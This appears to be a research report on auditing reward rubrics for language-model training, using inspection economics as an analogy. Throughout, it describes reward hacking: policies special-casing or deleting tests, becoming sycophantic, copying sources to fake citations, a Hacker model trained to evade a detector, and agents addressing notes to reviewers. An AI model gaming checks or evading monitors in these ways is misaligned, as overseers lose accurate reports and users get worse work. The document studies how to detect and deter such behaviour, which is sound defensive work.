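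Restaurants and food shops can react to warning of an inspection within a day. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, studied Los Angeles County buildings that house several food businesses, such as hotels and food courts. Inspectors sometimes visit only one of the businesses and sometimes visit several on the same day, which may give the later ones some warning. He compared each of 1,913 businesses with itself under both conditions, using 9,545 inspections between October 2015 and March 2018.

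Inspectors found 7.75 percent more violations, and 16.3 percent more of the most serious type, when a business was the only one inspected that day than when it was one of several. These differences are small in absolute terms, at about 3.9 violations per visit instead of 3.6, and 0.20 of the most serious type instead of 0.17. The true effect of surprise is probably larger, because the first business visited on a day with several inspections gets no warning either. However, an inspector with only one business to visit might also look more carefully, and the comparison can't separate that from surprise.

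Most studies of inspections rely on the inspectors' records alone, so they can't compare behavior during a check with behavior at other times. Nursing homes are an exception because payroll and survival data exist for every week. Gandhi and colleagues point to one other exception, Zou (2021), which used satellite measurements of air quality to identify breaches of the Clean Air Act on days without monitoring. Auditors of language models could do the same by keeping an inexpensive, continuous record of a behavior dimension and comparing it with the results of their occasional audits.

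### What happens when a measure stops counting?

Developers who change a rubric may remove old criteria to make room for new ones. British general practice offers evidence about what happens after such a removal. The United Kingdom's Quality and Outcomes Framework pays family doctors according to quality indicators, such as how many patients with a certain condition have had a recommended test. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) used medical records from 2010 to 2017 to track 12 indicators that lost their payments in 2014 and six that kept them.

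Three years after payments ended for 12 indicators, recorded quality was significantly lower on all of them, the Jersey Evening Post reported. Thyroid testing for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 9.2 percent, and blood sugar testing for patients with serious mental illness fell by 37.5 percent. Four of the six indicators that kept their payments showed no clinically important change.

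Part of the decline may be in record-keeping, since doctors who are no longer paid to record advice may still give it. The fall in laboratory testing is harder to explain that way and suggests that care itself changed, though not necessarily for the worse. In Pulse, a publication for health professionals, the doctors' representative Andrew Green argued that some decline was expected because patients don't need some of these checks every year, which would mean the payments had funded some unnecessary work.

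Scotland went further and abolished the payments in 2016, while England kept them. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* compares the two countries. Relative to England, recorded quality in Scotland fell on 12 of 16 indicators after one year and on 10 of 16 after three. The largest declines were in complex tasks that doctors recorded by ticking a box, such as planning mental health care and screening the feet of diabetic patients. Control of blood pressure and blood sugar also got worse. Scotland kept collecting the data for those three years, so measurement alone was not enough to maintain recorded quality.

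However, rates of flu vaccination and drug treatment to prevent blood clots in patients with heart disease did not change. Doctors evidently had reasons other than these payments to continue with both. Performance on an unrewarded dimension can therefore stay steady, so auditors need to measure it before assuming it has declined.

None of this shows what happened to care that had never been on the list. If the payments had drawn effort away from such care, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of competing tasks would predict, that care should have improved once the payments stopped. According to a study plan published by CPRD, a British source of patient data for research, earlier work had considered only the patients and activities that lost their payments, not the wider effects on other care. There is also little sign that doctors moved their effort to the indicators that still paid, since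 most of those changed little, although practices may already have been close to the maximum on them.

### How far does the comparison with training go?

Nursing homes raise their effort before an inspection because managers know roughly when it will come. Training changes a policy only in response to rewards it has already received, so a schedule of audits cannot by itself make a policy prepare for them. Suppose auditors penalize a flaw briefly at regular intervals, and the judge rewards it the rest of the time. The flaw should be rarest just after each audit period and most common just before the next one. If behavior instead improves before a scheduled audit, the policy may be getting information about the timing from another source, such as a date or another clue in its task.

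The threat of punishment also affects people differently from a policy shaped only by rewards. In Olken's experiment, audits conducted only after construction reduced missing spending about as much as audits conducted both during and after it, so the prospect of an audit had changed behavior before any auditor could find a fault. Criminal prosecution was rare, but auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, and the effect was strongest where the village head faced an election within two years. People can weigh a large loss they have never experienced, whereas a policy shaped only by rewards has to commit the fault and be caught, probably many times. Li and colleagues showed that a larger penalty can't always make up for rare checks.

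Substitution may also be slower in training. An accountant who receives a tax notice can choose another line of the return to change, but a policy shaped only by rewards can switch only to a shortcut that already appears in some of its attempts. This limit is weaker for agents that reason about how they are scored. The agents in the ExploitGym incident worked out new ways to cheat within a single run.

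Doctors can also stop a task as soon as the payment for it ends, but a policy keeps its habits until further training changes them. A developer who drops a criterion in the last step before release will see almost no effect. If training continues for long afterward, the habit can fade as the policy shifts effort to the remaining criteria, and the original audit results will no longer describe the policy that users receive.

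## Which dimensions should auditors inspect?

Auditors can inspect only the dimensions that someone has thought of. These make up the audit pool, from which auditors draw the checks for each audit. Theory gives little help in choosing which dimensions to add. For instance, Wang and Huang's distortion index has the same value for every uninspected dimension. Auditors have to find candidates by examining what the policy does, decide how often to check each one, and estimate how many they have missed.

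### Finding candidates

One simple method is to show reviewers two outputs for the same task, one from an early checkpoint and one from a later one, without revealing which is which. The reviewers describe the differences before they see any rubric, because a rubric would draw their attention to the dimensions it lists. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubric-free judging to expose gaps in rubrics, but that shows only which output is better, while this method also requires reviewers to explain what changed.

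*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) automated a similar comparison. Before each training update, the current policy and an older copy each answered the same prompt eight times. A language model compared the answers in pairs, listed differences that the rubric did not cover, and turned the useful ones into new weighted criteria. After it merged duplicates, about eight new criteria remained per prompt. The judge then scored the policy on both these and the original human-written criteria.

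The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in several ways and tested it on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which measure chat ability, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Human-written criteria only | 46.4% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
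| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Plus comparisons with the initial policy | 54.0% | 55.7% | 37.6% |
| Plus comparisons with the previous step's policy | 55.0% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

Comparing answers worked better than reading them one at a time. However, the single answers all came from the initial policy, so part of the advantage may come from seeing the current policy's answers. The comparison also worked when the older policy was only one step behind. One update changes a policy only slightly, so most differences between the two policies' answers are probably due to chance, and the method may help mainly by contrasting good answers with bad ones. An auditor who wants to know what training has changed should compare checkpoints that are much further apart.

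In the same experiment, answer length was one dimension that needed inspection. Training on the human-written criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but the length-corrected win rate went from 28.2 percent to 28.0 percent. Longer answers seem to account for nearly all of the gain. With the new criteria, the corrected rate rose to between 30.4 and 31.5 percent.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that, if the judge scores and weights the listed criteria correctly, the error in each training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. A rubric that omits one crucial requirement can therefore be worse than one that omits ten trivial ones, so auditors should look for important omissions first.

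Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used changing rubrics to train an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. At each step, a language model read all of the agent's answers to a question, along with its searches, and proposed new criteria. Some rewarded strengths that the rubric didn't cover, and others penalized bad behavior, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. Training without these additions lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued.

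The system discards any criterion on which all the answers to a question score the same. This does little harm in training, because tied scores can't be used to rank the answers, but it could seriously weaken an audit. If every answer copies its sources, they all score the same on the criterion against copying, so the system discards it. Developers could avoid this by moving discarded criteria into the audit pool.

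Auditors can also catch a shared fault by measuring many features of the policy's outputs at every checkpoint. For a coding agent, these might include the number of files it changes, the test files it edits, its network connections, and how often its code comments mention a reviewer. Counting those mentions would have revealed Mythos Preview's notes to "the reviewer". But with 200 features and the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, about ten will appear to change by chance. Auditors should confirm each change on fresh outputs before adding it to the pool. A control run with random rewards can then show whether the information in the reward caused the change.

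### Testing the rubric itself

Developers can look for gaps in a rubric before training begins, instead of waiting for the policy to find them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write an answer meant to earn full marks despite a serious defect. If the judge gives it full marks and a separate model confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it. A reviewer model checks that the revision preserves the other valid criteria, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric asked only for the capital of France, so an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia earned full marks.

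The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the strongest alternative and 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an answer, accuracy fell to 71.7 percent. When it wrote an answer that satisfied the rubric but did not deliberately include a defect, accuracy was 72.8 percent. This suggests that human auditors, too, should produce an output that exploits the rubric instead of only listing what might go wrong.

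Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on the repaired rubrics, and these rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. This is only indirect evidence that the repairs reduced exploitation, because the researchers measured answer quality and did not count exploits. Their attacker may also miss shortcuts that a policy would find over thousands of training steps.

A criterion in the rubric may still need an audit if the judge gives credit too easily. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) describe a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge gives it credit anyway.

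To measure how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. Auditors could run the same test on every criterion in a rubric and add to the audit pool any that still earn credit after the deletion, because the judge is hardly checking them.

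During training, Fan and Yoon's own remedy gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails and rewrites unclear criteria, without adding new ones. It accepts a new wording only if the change improves agreement with stronger judges and keeps the original meaning. The judge must also confirm that the answer contains and supports whatever a criterion requires. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult set of medical conversations, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after training with a fixed judge and rubric, and 13.0 with this method.

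When Fan and Yoon trained a new copy with the final rubric from the start, it scored only 9.0. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be partly due to chance. It could also mean that the criteria worth emphasizing late in training differ from those that matter at the beginning. If so, auditors can't simply reuse a list of dimensions from the end of an earlier run.

These four studies judge new or revised criteria mainly by their effect on test scores, but auditors need to know how often each method finds a fault that nobody has listed. Researchers could measure this by planting known faults, such as the bias toward self-praise in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and counting how many each method identifies. They could include human reviewers in the same test, since language models did the comparing and rewriting in all four studies.

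### Exploits that spread

A known exploit may be a clue to where others will appear. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models against each other. The Hacker is trained to earn high scores from a fixed reward model without being detected by the Auditor, a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. The researchers then trained a new policy on a reward that shrinks as this probability falls.

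With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that gamed the tests on coding tasks rose from 3.8 percent to 56.9 percent in ordinary training, but only to 18.4 percent with the Auditor. The share that passed a separate, hidden set of tests was slightly higher with the Auditor (38.4 percent) than in ordinary training (37.1 percent).

The Hacker's behavior on other tasks matters more for choosing dimensions. After training only on gaming code tests, it also became more sycophantic. It gave up correct answers under user pressure 58.7 percent of the time, up from 36.2 percent, although nothing in its training rewarded this. Conversely, training on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent.

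If auditors find one exploit, they should look for others, even in seemingly unrelated tasks. Marks and colleagues' model also began to exploit errors that its training had not targeted. But Beigi and colleagues compared the Hacker with the same model before its Hacker training, so drift could explain some of the increase. The Hacker was also trained to evade detection, which puts it under different pressure from an ordinary policy. All the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

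The exploits transfer more easily than the ability to detect them. Beigi and colleagues measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or overlong answers scored 0.75 to 0.77 at detecting the other. Scores for transfer to or from code gaming were only 0.55 to 0.62. One general detector is therefore unlikely to replace separate checks for each dimension.

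Their results also show why auditors who track features should measure the share of outputs with extreme values as well as the average. Suspect answers with high scores became more common during training, reaching 26 percent of outputs for sycophancy and 42 percent for code gaming, while the rest of the outputs did not shift in the same way. When such a group is still small, it barely changes the average.

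### Dividing a limited number of checks

Once the pool contains several dimensions, auditors have to decide how often to check each one. If they penalize the flaws they find, a flaw stops paying when

inspection probability × detection rate × penalty > gain

The gain is the extra reward from an uncaught flaw. The detection rate is the chance that auditors notice the flaw when they check for it. The penalty is the full difference in reward between an uncaught flaw and a caught one. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the gain was 3 and the penalty 6, so checking a third of the passing answers was not enough.

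Suppose a coding agent can gain 2 by deleting a failing test, 5 by special-casing the tests, and 1 by sending the user's data to an outside service that helps with the task. An inspection always catches the behavior it checks for, and the penalty is 20. To cancel these gains, auditors need to inspect the three behaviors with probabilities of 2/20, 5/20 and 1/20, which add up to an average of 0.40 checks per attempt.

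If the auditors can average only 0.20 checks per attempt, they can't cancel every gain, but they can minimize the largest remaining gain, m. Reducing the gains of 5 and 2 to m takes (5 − m)/20 + (2 − m)/20 checks per attempt, and setting this equal to 0.20 gives m = 1.5. The auditors should check for special-casing in 0.175 of attempts and for deleted tests in 0.025. They should not check for data transfers, because the gain from those is only 1, which is already below 1.5.

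All three flaws still increase the reward, but by less. That reduction is worthwhile because, under the formula for the trained policy, the final odds of a flaw rise exponentially with the reward it adds.

One approach comes from game theory. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a defender that has several targets but can audit only one at a time, so it chooses a probability of auditing each. An adversary who knows these probabilities attacks whichever target offers the highest expected payoff. One of the paper's examples is a hospital checking whether employees have looked at patients' records without permission. The hospital assumes employees know how it audits, so its plan does not depend on secrecy.

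The defender also chooses how severe the punishment will be, and harsher punishment can do harm. Heavy fines in a hospital, for example, can create a climate of fear that makes everyone less productive. To find the best plan, the defender considers each target in turn, assumes the adversary will attack it, and works out the best inspection probabilities and punishment for that case. The defender then picks the best of these results. The calculation is difficult because the probabilities and the punishment are multiplied together. Blocki and colleagues provide an algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best plan in a reasonable time.

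They also show that if the best plan includes some punishment and does not always audit the attacked target, the defender either leaves each of the other targets unaudited or audits it just enough to make it exactly as attractive as the attacked one. The split for the coding agent has this form, with equal gains of 1.5 from two flaws and no checks on the third.

An adversary in the game attacks a single target, but a policy can often commit several flaws in the same attempt. This matters when the flaws do unequal harm. Suppose a data transfer does ten times as much harm as either of the other flaws. The defender could still leave it unchecked against an adversary limited to one attack, because that adversary gains more from the other two, but a policy can both send the data and special-case the tests.

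One way to allow for this is to multiply each remaining gain by the harm and keep the largest product as low as possible. Another is to make as many flaws as possible unprofitable. The table compares these with the original split, showing the checks per attempt and, in parentheses, the remaining gain:

| Flaw | Checks needed to cancel the gain | Lowest maximum gain | Lowest maximum of gain × harm | Most flaws canceled |
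|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a failing test | 0.10 | 0.025 (1.5) | 0.005 (1.9) | 0.10 (0) |
| Special-casing the tests | 0.25 | 0.175 (1.5) | 0.155 (1.9) | 0.05 (4) |
| Sending data outside | 0.05 | 0 (1) | 0.040 (0.2) | 0.05 (0) |

How auditors should split their checks depends partly on whether one flaw can replace another. Deleting a failing test and special-casing it serve the same purpose, so auditors should keep the optimization gains from these two flaws about equal to stop one from replacing the other. A data transfer doesn't replace either of them, so its harm can justify separate checks.

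Auditors who miss some flaws need to check more often to deter them. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find security vulnerabilities. Qwen2.5-72B found 91 percent of them in C files that contained one each, but only 39 percent in files that contained nine. If auditors detected special-casing at these rates, canceling its gain would take 0.27 checks per attempt at the higher rate and 0.65 at the lower. A larger penalty can make up for missed flaws only up to a point, because Group Relative Policy Optimization limits how strongly any penalty can push the policy. A larger penalty also does more damage when auditors mistake honest work for a flaw.

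Specialized auditors add another constraint. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the game to several auditors who can each check only some of the targets. Suppose half of the 0.20 checks come from someone who can read only network logs. Those 0.10 checks are twice as many as needed to cancel the gain from data transfers. The other 0.10 should all go to special-casing, but the remaining gain from special-casing is then 3 instead of 1.5.

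These calculations assume that auditors know each gain in advance. The undo test lets them estimate the gain from a flaw that has already appeared, but not from one they haven't seen. Li and colleagues' results fit the deterrence condition, but their experiment had almost perfect detection and only one exploit, so it did not test dividing checks among several flaws. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) also leaves open how to extend its audit policies to checks that are noisy or cover only part of the behavior.

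### Estimating what nobody has listed

Dividing the audit budget well does not help auditors find flaws outside the audit pool. But they can estimate how many kinds of flaw they are missing by using capture-recapture, a method for estimating the size of animal populations. Biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. The tagged share of the second group indicates what share of the population they caught the first time. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in large software projects.

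For an audit, two reviewers examine the same outputs separately and list the kinds of fault they find. Suppose the first finds 12 kinds, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 10, or 60 percent. If she found the same share of all the kinds that exist, the total is

N = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 of an estimated 20 kinds, so about 4 remain unseen. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. An overlap of 7 would give a total of about 17, and an overlap of 5 would give 24.

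The reviewers need to keep their findings separate until both lists are complete, because any hint between them increases the overlap. They also need to examine the same checkpoint, since the method normally assumes that the population does not change between samples. Someone then has to decide which entries describe the same fault. If one reviewer writes "changes unrelated files" and the other writes "deletes settings", counting these as separate faults reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

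The simple formula assumes that every kind of fault is equally likely to be found, and that one reviewer finding a fault doesn't make the other more likely to find it. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) points out that such assumptions are hard to verify, because nobody observes the cases that every survey missed.

The estimate is too low when reviewers share blind spots. Suppose there are 30 kinds of fault, but 10 of them leave no trace in the transcripts. Two reviewers who read only transcripts could find 12 and 10 of the other 20, with 6 in common, as in the example. The formula would still give a total of 20, which would imply that the reviewers had missed 4 kinds, when they had missed 14.

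The same problem occurs if some faults are merely harder to find. Suppose 10 of the 30 kinds are obvious and each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, while the other 20 are subtle and the chance is 10 percent. On average, each reviewer finds 11 kinds, and about 8.3 are on both lists. The estimated total is 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 14.6. The reviewers have found 13.7 kinds between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about one, when they had missed more than 16.

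Reviewers with different specialties can cause the opposite error. If one reads code and the other reads network logs, they may find few of the same faults even when together they have found most of them. It is better for both reviewers to have access to all the records and to differ in background and method.

With many reviewers, auditors can use a method Anne Chao published in 1984 to estimate how many kinds of fault they have missed. If reviewers found f₁ kinds exactly once and f₂ kinds exactly twice, at least about f₁²/(2f₂) more remain. With 12 kinds found once and 8 found twice, that is at least about 9 more. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Chao's method to language models, but to count useful parts of prompts rather than faults. According to the paper, the estimate tends to be too low and covers only what its own sampling process could have produced.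 Auditors would face the same limit, because adding reviewers would not reveal a network connection that nobody recorded.

Language models could serve as inexpensive extra reviewers, but their mistakes may not be independent. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, most models reported only three or four of the nine vulnerabilities in a file. If several models stop after finding the same obvious ones, their lists will mostly match, and the formula will give an estimate near zero for the number missed.

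Auditors can also plot the number of kinds of failure they have found against the number of failures they have examined. If the curve is still rising steeply, their list of kinds is incomplete. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of recurring kinds grows only logarithmically, so each doubling of the failures examined would add about the same number of new kinds. It bases this on final counts from existing catalogues of failures. Testing the proposal would require counting the kinds found in samples of different sizes from the same use of a model.

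Researchers could test capture-recapture on a policy with 20 planted faults of varying subtlety. Two reviewers would search for the faults separately, and the researchers would compare the estimated total with the true one. They could then repeat the test with pairs of reviewers from similar and different backgrounds to measure how much shared blind spots lower the estimate.

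## Does rotating or concealing the inspected dimensions help?

Auditors who can check only a few dimensions at a time could vary which ones they check, in the hope that the policy will then behave well on all of them. The difficulty is that training responds to average reward. If the judge scores criterion k with probability pₖ, and the criterion has weight wₖ and verdict gₖ, then, leaving aside the division by the total weight,

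average reward = Σ pₖwₖgₖ

A fixed list with weights pₖwₖ would give the same average. A criterion with a weight of 4 that the judge scores a quarter of the time counts as much as one with a weight of 1 that it always scores. A dimension outside the audit pool has a pₖ of zero, so it carries no weight however unpredictable the draws are.

Random draws can still help, because they spread a limited number of checks over more dimensions. In the earlier example of neglect, people valued four dimensions equally, but the judge always inspected the same two, and true value fell from 20 to 16.6. If the judge instead inspects a random two of the four each time, each dimension has an average reward weight of 0.5 and, with λ still at 0.8, an effective weight of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. Because the four weights are equal, the policy puts 25 units of effort into each dimension, and true value returns to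 20. Inspecting all four every time would give the same true value but require twice as many checks. If the judge draws two dimensions from a pool of only three, however, true value is about 18.7, and the dimension outside the pool gets only 2.4 units of effort.

Spreading the checks across dimensions weakens the incentive on each one. A judge that scores each criterion half the time halves the average reward for meeting it and the average penalty for a flaw.

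### Training on a random part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested random draws directly. At every training step, they removed a newly drawn random share of the criteria from each rubric, keeping at least three. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the scores stayed comparable.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical or science questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, using medical rubrics that averaged about 30 criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the trained models' answers to new questions. The new questions came from HealthBench-Hard for the medical models and from ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, for the science models. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so the researchers used it only for measurement.

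Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. In science the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 percent to about 46 by step 600. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for this model, with the late average covering steps 400 to 600:

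| Share of criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, late average | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped and 21.5 points without dropout. The advantage lasted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data. But a developer who ran the stronger judge every 20 steps could have gained more by stopping at the peak. In science, the best checkpoint without dropout scored about 10 points higher than the average late in training with dropout.

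Dropping half the criteria helped most where answers needed substance. By the end of ordinary training, answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. The stronger judge accepted 44.0 percent of the criteria about taking the patient's context into account when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 31.3 percent after ordinary training. The share for communication criteria was almost unchanged, at 35.9 percent compared with 35.4 percent. The training judge accepted nearly the same share of all criteria in both runs, so a developer who relied on it would not have noticed any benefit.

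Most of these results come from one training run per setting. The researchers repeated the run for the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2 percent in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Chance can therefore shift a score by about 3 points, more than the 2-point medical gain in the table. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance.

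### Why would dropping criteria help?

If random draws only reproduce a weighted list, dropout should have made no difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the explanation is noise. Dropping each criterion with probability f multiplies every answer's average lead over its group by 1 − f, and the training algorithm's rescaling removes that factor. The variance of the lead, however, is

f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²δₖ²

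where δₖ is the difference between the answer's verdict on criterion k and the group's average verdict.

For example, two answers might each lead their group by 4 points on the full rubric, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. With f at one half, both have an average lead of 2, but the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4 at each step, while the second's is between 1 and 3 in 14 cases out of 16. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a much noisier signal than a broad improvement does, which may slow the shortcut's spread. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism. It would fit the slower decline in their results, since noise delays a shortcut without removing its average advantage.

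The rescaling can also change what the policy learns. Suppose answer A meets a criterion worth 4 points, answer B meets one worth 1, and they are otherwise equal. On the full rubric, A always wins. If the judge scores only one of these two criteria, chosen at random, each answer wins half the time. Group Relative Policy Optimization divides by the spread of scores within the group, so a 1-point win for B changes the policy as much as a 4-point win for A, and the weights no longer matter. Auditors who draw one check at a time should therefore draw important dimensions more often instead of giving them larger weights.

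Dropping too much of the rubric may do harm. On the medical questions, the late average with about 60 percent of the criteria dropped was 27.7 percent, half a point lower than without dropout. Yang and colleagues had expected dropout to fail once the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. The variance formula can't explain the lower score, because f(1 − f) is almost the same at 60 percent (0.24) as at 50 percent (0.25). But the half-point difference is well within the variation between repeated runs.

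Similar criteria weaken the method, because a shortcut that is no longer rewarded under one may still be rewarded under another. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. The researchers grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a whole. This improved the stronger judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size. The largest gain is doubtful because that medical model had two runs of each method, and in the other pair of runs, dropping criteria separately did better by 1.1 points.

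Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. This run averaged 27.0 percent on the medical questions late in training, the lowest of any run. A shortcut that the policy is still learning appears in some answers and not in others, so this weighting may have reinforced it. The researchers used a simplified version of POW3R and again did only one run. Li and colleagues' targeted audits also concentrated on a few cases, but they almost eliminated an exploit. Their auditor supplied new information about which answers were wrong, while POW3R only gave more weight to some of the same judge's verdicts.

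None of this tests human audits, or agents that change files and call tools. The test questions used different criteria from those in training, so the gains extended beyond the exact wording of the training rubrics, but both sets of criteria covered similar qualities. The experiment did not measure behavior that no rubric mentioned, such as an unlogged data transfer. *RubricArmor* (2026) also points out that dropout does not fix defects in the rubric itself.

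### Taking turns or drawing afresh

The averaging argument depends on the checks changing faster than the policy. Human auditors are more likely to keep the same checks for a long time before switching to others in the pool, and then the order of the checks matters.

If four checks take turns, each active for 200 training steps, then each is absent for the next 600. A policy that can learn a shortcut in 50 steps has ample time to do so in each gap. If it also takes 50 steps to lose the shortcut once penalties resume, the shortcut will be present for about 600 of every 800 steps, so a checkpoint saved at a random moment will contain it about three times out of four.

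Suppose the auditors instead choose one of the four checks at random at every step. The chance that a given check goes unused for the next 50 steps is 0.75 to the power of 50, or less than one in a million. If the shortcut adds 1 to the reward when its check is absent and subtracts 5 when it is present, its average effect is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5 under both schedules. Random draws keep the effect close to that average throughout training, while long turns give 600 steps at +1 followed by 200 steps at −5.

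| Schedule for a given check | Steps without it | Effect on a shortcut learned in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of 200 steps, four checks | 600 | The policy learns it in every gap |
| Turns of 10 steps, four checks | 30 | The check returns before the policy has fully learned it |
| Random quarter of steps | 3 on average | Almost no gap is long enough |
| Random 1 percent of steps | 99 on average | About 60 percent of gaps are long enough |

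The last row shows that randomness is not enough if checks are rare. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted biases, exploitation began after 68 to 478 steps, according to *Checking the Checkers*. It began later when the bias was less related to the task, and in two of eight cases it never began. A 600-step gap between checks would have been long enough for exploitation to begin in the other six. These times depend on the size of the planted bonus, so a weaker incentive might take longer to have an effect.

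People can't check each dimension every few steps. If auditors inspect the policy once every 1,000 steps, it could learn most of these shortcuts between inspections, whether the auditors choose their checks at random or in a fixed order. Their findings are then useful mainly for measuring behavior and correcting the reward. To deter a shortcut continuously, developers need to automate the check and run it at almost every step.

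Fresh draws also fail if the policy can detect which checks are active. If the developer included the drawn criteria in the prompt, for example, training could teach the policy to satisfy only those criteria. The draw should therefore happen after the policy has finished its answer or task.

### Does secrecy deter a policy as it deters people?

The economic case for secrecy goes back to at least 1830, when Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. Whether his argument applies to a policy depends on why secrecy works.

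Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares police on a road with questions on an exam. G officers can each watch one of Z miles, the fine is K, and speeding is worth V per mile to a driver. If the officers' positions are secret, the expected fine per mile is KG/Z. Drivers obey the limit everywhere if this exceeds V and speed everywhere otherwise. If the police announce their positions and K exceeds V, drivers obey the limit on those G miles and speed on the rest.

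With 10 officers, 100 miles of road and a fine of 50, the expected fine is 5 per mile if the officers' positions are secret. If drivers value speeding at 2 per mile, secret patrols prevent all of it, while announced positions would prevent it on only 10 miles. But if drivers value speeding at 8 per mile, secret patrols prevent none of it, and the police do better to announce where they are. Lazear also considers having officers patrol at random within a limited, announced area. They could announce a stretch of 62 miles, where the expected fine would be 500/62, or just over 8 per mile, and deter speeding on all of it. The California Highway Patrol did something similar on a holiday weekend in 2004, when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80.

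This reasoning carries over to training fairly well, because it depends only on the average penalty. If auditors spread a fixed number of checks over too many dimensions, a flaw in any of them can still raise expected reward after penalties, so they may do better to concentrate the checks on fewer dimensions. This can work without an announcement to the policy, as long as the policy receives enough penalties to learn from. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because Lazear's drivers switch abruptly from speeding everywhere to speeding nowhere, whereas a modest penalty in training can make a flaw rarer even if the flaw still raises expected reward.

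Concentrated checks can also work when the choice of target is arbitrary. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives an example in which half of 100 citizens would commit a crime unless they were certain to be caught, and the police can check 50 people. Half the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, and both groups are equally inclined to crime. If the police check people at random, 50 people offend. If they check everyone with brown eyes instead, 25 do.

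Police in the Belgian province of East Flanders used a related scheme between 2000 and 2003, announcing radar controls in advance and moving them from road to road on a fairly mechanical schedule. The theory assumes that people know how closely the police are watching their group and can't easily switch groups, as when groups are defined by eye color. But a policy can often replace one flaw with another, so auditors who concentrate on a few dimensions should cover interchangeable flaws together.

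A different argument for secrecy depends on caution. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to a worker who finds one of two tasks easier, when the employer doesn't know which. The harder task costs him λ times as much effort. The employer wants both done, but no choice of announced pay schemes that reward each task at a constant rate can make both kinds of worker do both tasks. Suppose the employer instead commits to a coin toss that will pay rate β for one task and kβ for the other. A worker who dislikes risk will even out his efforts to protect himself from an unlucky toss. If he works on both tasks, the difference between his efforts is

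ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

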